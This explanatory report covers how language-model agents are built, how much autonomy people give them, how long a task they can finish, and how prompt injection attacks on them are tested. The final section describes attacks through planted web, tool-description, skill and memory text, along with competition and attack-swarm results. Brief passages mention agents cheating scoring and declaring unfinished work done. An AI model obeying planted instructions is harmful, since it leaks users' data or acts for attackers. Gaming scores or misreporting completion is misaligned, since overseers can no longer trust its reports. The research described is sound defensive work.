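# Autonomous AI agents built on language models: how they work, what risks they create, and whether current rules address those risks

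## What an AI agent is and how one is built

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself it can only write, so it can explain how to book a flight but has no browser, calendar or credit card to book one with. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software that has these tools and acts on what the model writes.

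That surrounding software is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. It runs the agent's loop, stores its memory and carries out its requests. Researchers define "agent" differently. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, use the word for the model and its prompts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use it for the whole system, including the scaffold, which is what companies sell and what acts on the world. Chen and colleagues report that the scaffold, more than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can finish.

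An agent differs from a chatbot mainly in that its mistakes can cause harm directly. Bad code from a chatbot usually does harm only once a person runs it, but an agent can run the code itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a study of 30 prominent products. To be included, a product had to be able to take a broad goal, reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, choose its own tools and change something outside the conversation.

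### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The scaffold first assembles a prompt, a long text containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may access or change, some facts about the computer and, last, the user's request. The scaffold sends this prompt to the model, which produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a program, open a page, send a message or make a payment.

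The scaffold, not the model, carries out each call. It adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message without a tool call.

Planning doesn't require a separate component. In Codex, the model calls a tool to write down a list of steps, and calls it again to change the list. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message, whether or not the job is finished. This is a weakness, and Chen and colleagues count declaring a half-finished job done among the typical failures on long tasks.

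Suppose a user in Berlin asks an agent to book a flight and three nights in Lisbon for a conference in May, spending no more than €900 in total. The agent might handle the request as follows.

| Step | What the agent reads | Permission it uses | Where a person could step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: the request enters the prompt | The request and standing instructions | None | The user can spell out what counts toward the €900 |
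| Plan: dates, flight, hotel, payment | Its own prompt | None | The user can correct the plan |
| Tool call: open the calendar | Entries for that week | Read access to the calendar | The user can refuse to connect it |
| Tool call: search for flights and hotels | Travel sites | Web access | The user can watch and pause |
| Result: flight €520, hotel €450, total €970 | The search results | None | The agent can ask what to give up |
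| Revised plan: accept a stopover, flight €430, total €880 | A second set of results | Web access | The user can reject the stopover |
| Tool call: log in and pay | The checkout pages | Stored password and card | The scaffold can hold the payment until the user approves |
| Result: two bookings | The confirmation pages | Web access | The user can cancel while the refund terms allow |
| Stop: closing message | The record of the whole run | None | The user can check the bookings against the request |

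An agent's permissions are what its accounts and credentials technically allow it to do, and they can be much broader than its instructions. In this example, the user set the €900 limit only in the prompt. If the bank allows up to €5,000 on the card, the agent can spend that much.

Codex has limits of both kinds. The prompt includes instructions on when the model should ask before running a command, and a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, confines the commands it runs. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

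Everything the agent reads goes into the same prompt as its instructions. A hotel page could contain a planted instruction to book the most expensive room, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

### Memory

An agent's short-term memory is its prompt, which has a maximum size called the context window. Engineers measure this window in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Each search result for the Lisbon trip uses up some of the window. When Codex nears the limit, it compacts the conversation by replacing the long record with a shorter one, then continues.

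A summary always leaves something out. If "no more than €900 in total" is dropped while the agent is comparing its fortieth hotel, the agent will keep booking competently but without a budget. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that compaction can silently erase safety constraints from the start of a task. This happens because a summary keeps what looks relevant to the work, and a prohibition doesn't look relevant until the agent is about to break it.

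Long-term memory sits outside the prompt, in files or databases that the scaffold can search later. An agent might use it to store the name on a user's passport and the user's dislike of early flights. It can also preserve a plan when the context grows too long. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the lead agent saves its plan to memory at the outset because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. Even a large context window does not replace long-term memory, because its contents do not carry over to a new session.

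### Tools, connectors and skills

A tool can be anything that software can operate, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting tools to AI applications, and its documentation compares it to a USB-C port. A company that builds one MCP server for its booking system can offer it to every agent that supports the standard.

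Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user interacts with. It opens a separate client for each server, so the calendar, the airline and the hotel in the Lisbon example each have their own connection. The host keeps the full conversation, asks for the user's consent and handles authorisation, while each server should receive only the information it needs. The hotel's server should not see the calendar, for example, but this depends on the host, which is responsible for enforcing these boundaries.

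MCP has spread quickly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), its software kits passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, and the directory for Anthropic's own assistant listed over 950 servers. Anthropic no longer holds the standard alone, having contributed it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation (OpenAI, 2025).

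A skill is an add-on that gives an agent instructions for a kind of work, whereas an MCP server gives it something to operate. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and other files. The agent at first sees only the skill's name and a short description. It reads the main file if the skill looks relevant, and opens other files only as the task requires. An employer could write a travel skill that lists approved hotels and includes a script for adding up expenses. Willison (2025), a software developer who tracks these tools on his blog, reported that OpenAI added skills to the Codex documentation in December 2025, so a skill written for one company's agent may well end up in another's.

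Skills are convenient but risky, because the agent follows a stranger's instructions, and sometimes runs a stranger's code, with its own permissions. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct the agent to send data to outside parties, and advises users to install skills only from sources they trust.

### Several agents at once

In a multi-agent system, two or more agents pass work or messages to one another. Anthropic's research system has a lead agent that divides up a question and starts several subagents. The subagents search in parallel, each with its own context window, and report back to the lead agent. On the company's internal test in 2025, this system beat a single agent by 90.2%. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many.

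Delegation was hard to get right. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, and vague instructions led several subagents to run the same searches. The subagents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not steer them once they had started. For example, if the lead agent tells a flight agent and a hotel agent each to "stay under €900", both can obey and the trip can still cost almost €1,800.

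### The forms agents take

Most people meet agents through chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent or Manus. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so it would make the Lisbon booking in a browser on OpenAI's machines. Browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet work in the browser on the user's own machine, which may already be logged in to e-mail, a bank and an airline. They click, type and navigate much as a person would. Computer-use agents do the same across a whole desktop.

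Coding agents, such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, edit files and run commands. Because an agent that can write and run programs can do most office work through code, Staufer and colleagues included Claude Code in their index of general-purpose products.

An employee sets up an enterprise workflow agent on a platform such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or HubSpot Breeze, choosing its triggers, actions and limits, often by dragging boxes on a canvas. An incoming e-mail or a changed database record can then start the agent with nobody present. For example, a manager's approval of the conference could automatically trigger the Lisbon booking.

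Other assistants run on a user's own machine. OpenClaw, which is open source, drew much of the attention and worry about agents in early 2026. Running locally gives an agent easier access to the user's files and accounts, and makes the user responsible for security. Phone agents, such as Alibaba's MobileAgent, operate apps through the phone's screen. In the index, phone use was more common among Chinese products than elsewhere.

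### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement. They grade it by what is left for the user to do.

- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans the trip and does the booking, and the agent summarises fares or suggests searches on request. Microsoft Copilot is their example.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and perhaps keeps the choice of hotel, and the user can take over at any moment. They place Operator, OpenAI's 2025 browser agent, here.
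- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent leads but asks whether a stopover is acceptable. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, though there may be no way to take the controls. Staufer and colleagues put the "deep research" modes of chat products at this level or higher.
- Level 4, the user as approver. The agent picks the flight and the hotel and comes back only for a missing password, a dead end or a signature on the payment. ChatGPT Agent can reach this level, with approval at checkout.
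- Level 5, the user as observer. The agent books and pays. The user can read the log, and the only control left is an off-switch. HubSpot's Breeze agents work at this level when events trigger them automatically.

This scheme usefully treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can be designed to ask before each step. Autonomy is also separate from what the agent can access. An agent that searches fares all night unsupervised has high autonomy but little power to do damage, while one that has the company credit card and asks before every click has low autonomy but could do a lot of damage.

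Levels are of limited use for describing products because many products span several. ChatGPT Agent runs from level 2 to level 4, and Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not notice when a request moves it from conversation to action. At level 4, people who approve an agent's actions all day stop reading what they approve, a problem that Feng and colleagues raise as an open question.

The level numbers also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, compares several. On one of them, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", while on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant, at level 3. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that companies build for themselves, adopts Feng and colleagues' user-centred scale and calls for stricter controls as the level rises.

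### How errors add up

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still be likely to fail at a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what came before, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so about 90% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it would need 99.99% reliability per step. The Lisbon trip might take 20 steps, which at 99% reliability per step gives an 82% chance of finishing without an error.

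Real agents depart from this arithmetic, in both directions.

Agents can recover from some wrong steps, which improves their chance of finishing a long task. For example, an agent can rerun a search that returns an error. Anthropic's engineers found that telling an agent a tool was failing, and letting it adapt, worked surprisingly well. They also added automatic retries and checkpoints from which a run could resume. If an agent that errs on 1% of steps corrects nine in ten of its errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

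But an agent has to catch a mistake in time to repair it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents break down, describes how the options for recovery shrink as a task goes on and later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that pays for a non-refundable hotel and then finds no affordable flight has made only one mistake, but it can't get the money back. This is a good reason to require human approval at the payment step rather than spread approvals evenly over all twenty steps.

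They do worse because errors lead to more errors. The record of the agent's mistakes stays in the prompt, and the model continues from it. A manual review in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found signs of this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. According to the study, judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks, so these figures are rough.

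Whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task is still unsettled. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord began with the simplest model, a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the work. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the tasks it could complete 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it could complete half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had reported a wider gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with the 80% lengths a sixth to a quarter of the 50% lengths. After further analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the risk falls as the task proceeds.

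*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curves cannot establish this. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average risk at the first step is about 2.5%. After 50 steps, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so nearly all the remaining attempts are at easy tasks and the average risk is below 0.5%, even though the risk within each task has not changed. The average risk can therefore fall whether the risk within each task is constant, falling or rising.

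Zhao then tested a related assumption, that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In all four experiments, which used two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps the two versions shared. The tasks were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real tasks such as making bookings or writing software. Still, the result is evidence against estimating an agent's reliability on a long task by multiplying its success rates on short ones.

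### Who stands behind an agent

If the Lisbon trip costs €1,200, several parties could be at fault. The model developer may have trained a model that makes arithmetic errors. The agent provider, which built the scaffold and offers the product, may have let a summary omit the budget. A tool maker may have supplied a hotel connector that returned prices without tax. The deployer, here the user's employer, may have put the agent to use with a company card with no spending limit. The user may have approved the payment without looking at the total.

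Sometimes one company fills several of these roles. OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. This is unusual, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the products they studied depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that most of the companies selling them did not train those models. HubSpot, for example, builds its platform on OpenAI's models, and its business customers configure their own agents without being able to inspect the model. HubSpot cannot foresee every way those customers will use the agents. The airline and the hotel whose websites the agent uses are outside this chain and may have no agreement with any of the companies behind the agent.

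Any rule for agents has to assign its duties to someone along this chain, and a duty has little effect if that party cannot carry it out. For example, an employer can keep records of what its agent did only if the provider's product makes them available. For many of the enterprise agents in the index, public documents do not show whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

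## Surveys and usage data: how widely agents are used and with how much freedom

Nobody keeps a full count of AI agents. The evidence on their use consists of a catalogue of prominent products, surveys of companies, usage records that a few developers have published, and tests of the length of task an agent can finish. Many of the figures come from companies that sell agents or advise others on buying them.

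### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The 2025 AI Agent Index describes 30 products as they stood on December 31, 2025. Staufer and colleagues used language models with web search to collect 95 candidates, then made the final selection themselves. A product had to act with some independence and show at least one sign of influence, such as 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several AI safety and transparency initiatives. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill and general in purpose. These conditions exclude agents that companies build for their own use and specialised products such as agents for legal work.

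Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, including price, legal ownership, memory, approval requirements, emergency stops and safety tests. Each researcher handled the same fields for every product, which kept the answers consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry. The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries.

The team read public documents and tried some demos, but did not test how the agents behave. An entry of "none found" means that a company has published nothing, though it may have done the work privately. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied, and only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments, so the index is mostly an outsider's reading of what companies choose to disclose.

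Of the 30 products, 24 came out or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. This fits a surge in releases, but any list of software on sale at the end of 2025 would lean towards recent products even without one, because companies update what they sell and abandoned products drop off the list.

The findings on autonomy are more informative. They use Feng and colleagues' five levels, where the user has less to do at each higher level.

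| Type of agent | Products | Usual autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | 60% |
| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while a customer designs the agent, 3 to 5 once it runs | 66% |

The makers of the types that run with the least supervision also publish the least about safety. Perplexity's Comet and the agent from Browser Use give the user no easy way to steer a task once it has started. Twenty of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. One of these is HubSpot's Breeze, so its users may lack even the off-switch that users are supposed to keep at level 5.

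The safety fields cover eight subjects, including guardrails, sandboxing, outside testing and known incidents. Of the 240 entries for the 30 products, 135 were empty. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight subjects, while Manus and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, each had information on one. Only one of the five products from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, though Staufer and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly.

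The project's website, AI Agent Index, counts 13 products with the highest levels of autonomy and finds that only four of them, ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Companies more often publish tests of the underlying model, which leave out the tools, memory and permissions that the scaffold adds. A test showing that a model refuses to write a fraudulent e-mail, for example, would not establish whether a travel-booking agent built on that model will pay a fake hotel. Of the 30 products in the index, 25 disclose no internal safety results and 23 have no information on third-party testing.

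Outsiders also have trouble counting agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the products tell people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Six use browser labels and network addresses that make their visits look like ordinary human traffic. An airline, for example, may be unable to tell reliably how many of its website bookings come from agents.

### How many companies use agents

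In China, the share of enterprises that have adopted agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026, according to Zhou, Wang and Li (2026) in *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业*, an article about agents as "digital employees" for the state news agency Xinhua. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, republished the article. It credits the figures only to "survey data", without saying who ran the survey, how many firms answered or what counted as adoption. The increase is believable, but readers can't verify the exact figures.

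The article's examples show that the word "agent" covers a wide range of uses. The telecoms manufacturer ZTE has more than 80 "digital employees" at a factory complex in Nanjing, where agents decide which box should go to which production line and when. At the dairy company Mengniu, an employee who had never learned to program built an agent that diagnoses sick cows from a description of their symptoms, and the time to diagnosis and treatment at a farm fell from a day and a half to two hours. A survey question about whether a firm uses agents would not distinguish between these two companies.

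Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2026 global technology report by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, in which 88% of firms had integrated agents into their systems but only 24% were getting a return on the investment. They quote Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese institute, who attributes part of the gap to agents still being too unstable over long tasks for companies to trust them with core business. Returns also tend to come later than the spending, so some of these firms may need more time to see one.

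Staufer and colleagues cite an older survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which covered 1,993 companies in June and July 2025. In it, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, a figure between the Chinese one and KPMG's. The KPMG and McKinsey surveys are international, and neither headline figure is specific to the United States or Europe, so we can't use them to judge whether American or European firms are ahead of Chinese ones.

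The three figures don't form a trend either, because "adoption" has no common definition. Suppose an employer lets four people in its travel office try a booking agent for a month. The firm is "at least experimenting", so it belongs in McKinsey's 62%. It has probably not integrated the agent into its systems, so it would fall outside KPMG's 88%. Zhou and colleagues don't define adoption, so we can't tell whether the firm belongs in the Chinese 40.3%. The employer would still count as one firm if it later gave the agent to 10,000 staff.

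Companies also report on themselves, and they can overstate or understate their use of agents. A manager may call an old automated workflow an agent because the vendor has started to, or may not know that staff have installed OpenClaw on their laptops. Staufer and colleagues warn that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype, a fair concern about surveys by firms that sell advice on AI. The surveys support the claim that a large share of companies have tried agents, but they provide almost no evidence of how much work agents do or how closely people watch them.

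### What users approve and when they interrupt

Developers' logs are better evidence on supervision than surveys are, because they record what people actually did. The most detailed public analysis of such logs is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. It uses complete Claude Code sessions and 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

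Most stretches of unattended work are short. Anthropic measured each turn of Claude Code from the moment the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects the decline came from an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to narrower office tasks. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work in less time.

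By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that this leads to "approval fatigue", the problem of inattentive approvals that Feng and colleagues raised. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the approval rate at 93%, but that rate alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully. If 93% of the agent's requests were sensible, an attentive user would approve 93% of them, and so might someone who clicks "approve" on nearly everything. Telling these users apart would require data on how many bad requests they approved.

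Users can also let the agent run with automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the recorded reasons for interrupting only partly support it. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Some interruptions are therefore oversight, while others are impatience or a change of plan. The comparison also doesn't show how any one person's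 habits change, because people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic notes that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

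The data on tool calls from customers' agents are broader but less detailed. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on minimally complex tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a person can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of the code.

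About 8,000 calls in the sample, or only 0.8%, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. If these calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 300 calls on a task would take two or three irreversible actions.

These percentages are estimates. Claude, Anthropic's language model, classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the company's staff from inspecting the underlying data. The company could not tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether a customer's employee reviewed the work later. Sampling by tool call also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents. The logs cover only one company's models, and people may supervise other agents differently.

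### How long a task an agent can finish

Logs record how much freedom people give agents, which may be less than the agents could handle. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task agents can complete. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent on each task six times and checks for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring. Finally, it fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. The curve can be written as

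*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. On the same curve, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But for someone who is about to give an agent a company credit card, the seven minutes may matter more than the 12 hours.

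GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance on every task of about that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours.

The horizon has risen quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By November, recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,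 2026). The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with somewhat under fourfold a year from 2019 through 2025.

Estimates for individual models are much less certain than this pace. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because there were too few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their paper on that update.

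Two outside reanalyses help show which findings are reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

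METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check the answers to most of them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. In November it added tasks that need judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

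Anthropic compared its logs with METR's results and concluded that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. Opus 4.5's time horizon was nearly five hours, while the longest Claude Code turns lasted about 42 minutes, though Anthropic acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent seven times faster would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems. The median turn, at 45 seconds, supports the claim better, though many users may just have small jobs.

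### Use inside AI companies

The companies that build the models are among the heaviest users of agents. The AI Agent Index leaves this use out because it covers only public products. Outsiders know about it mainly from what the companies choose to publish.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers often run several coding agents at once. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents. At the top end, the figure reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026).

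People remain involved even where agents are used heavily. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successes over six months on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

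The Rundown AI points out that the company's success charts also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can make the agents look more successful than they are. For example, if 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones raises the success rate from 40% to 50%. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had more computing power, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

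## Laboratory tests of attacks on agents

Prompt injection lets an attacker take over an agent without breaking into the computer it runs on. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the agent, such as a customer who talks a company's support agent into revealing internal data. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, an e-mail or a file, and the victim's agent reads it while working. Most of the experiments below test the indirect form.

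### Why it works

Instructions and data reach the model as text in the same prompt. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agents of Chaos* that this weakness comes from the way these systems are built, so developers can't simply patch it like an ordinary bug. Training models to ignore commands in data such as a hotel description has worked fairly well, but nothing in the prompt's format guarantees that a model will ignore them.

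The agent also has permissions that the attacker lacks. A hotel can't read its guests' e-mail, but a guest's agent may be able to. A hotel that controls the agent's next step can use that access.

### Where attacks enter

Anything the agent reads while working can carry an attack, including images and audio if the model accepts them. Descriptions of tools and skills can also carry attacks, because the prompt contains them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious MCP server can look like an ordinary one while its tool descriptions contain instructions for the agent to pass on private data.

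Planted text that reaches an agent's long-term memory can stay there after the session in which the agent read it ends. Chu reports that MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries, got its entries into memory 98.2% of the time. But Chu's search, which ended in April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions.

*Bad Memory* (July 2026) tested instructions planted in the files that an agent loads as memory. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 detected a planted rule that promoted a brand, refused to act on it and warned the user. But it left the rule for the user to delete, so the rule was still there in later sessions. GPT-5.2 never carried out a planted instruction to use a tool without authorisation, but it didn't identify the text as malicious and moved it to another file. Both models would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only harmful actions in a single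 session.

An attacker can get an agent to reveal a stored password, or can impersonate someone the agent obeys, which requires no password.

Agents may also trust messages from other agents too much. Chhabra and colleagues cite a study by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4% of the agents tested were vulnerable to prompt injection and all were vulnerable to attacks that exploited trust between agents.

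### A public competition

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), used 44 scenarios and also allowed direct attacks. The later competition tested models that companies use, but it simulated the mailboxes, code repositories and web pages, so the results are about the models inside agents, not about finished products.

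Each scenario put an agent partway through a job and gave the attacker one place to insert text. In one, a user asked for a summary of urgent e-mails, and the attacker controlled a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker tried to make the agent mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its closing message gave no sign of it.

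About 3.2% of 271,588 attack attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. One family of nearly identical attack texts worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Of the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% also worked when the researchers reran them on the other models.

A rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

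1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success (*q*), we would expect participants to break about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%, because successful attacks were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. For a company that wants to use the model, whether its own use resembles one of those 13 scenarios therefore matters more than the 0.5% rate.

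Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks on a single turn, not as an estimate of how often users suffer them. That frequency also depends on how many people attempt attacks and what they want. A laboratory test can't measure either, but it can establish that an attack is possible and how often it works under test conditions.

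### Results for 2026 models

Newer models do much better on the same kind of test. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures come from Anthropic's own report on the model.

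In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether such scores mean that the problem is solved. They built 100 scenarios in which the planted text asks for something harmless but unrelated to the task. In one, the text has to trick an agent that is booking a chemistry tutor into logging a blood-pressure reading. Harmless goals test whether the model can tell whose instructions to follow, because it can't pass just by recognising danger. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and refined the text over up to 320 tries per scenario.

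| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 tries | Scenarios resisted after all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

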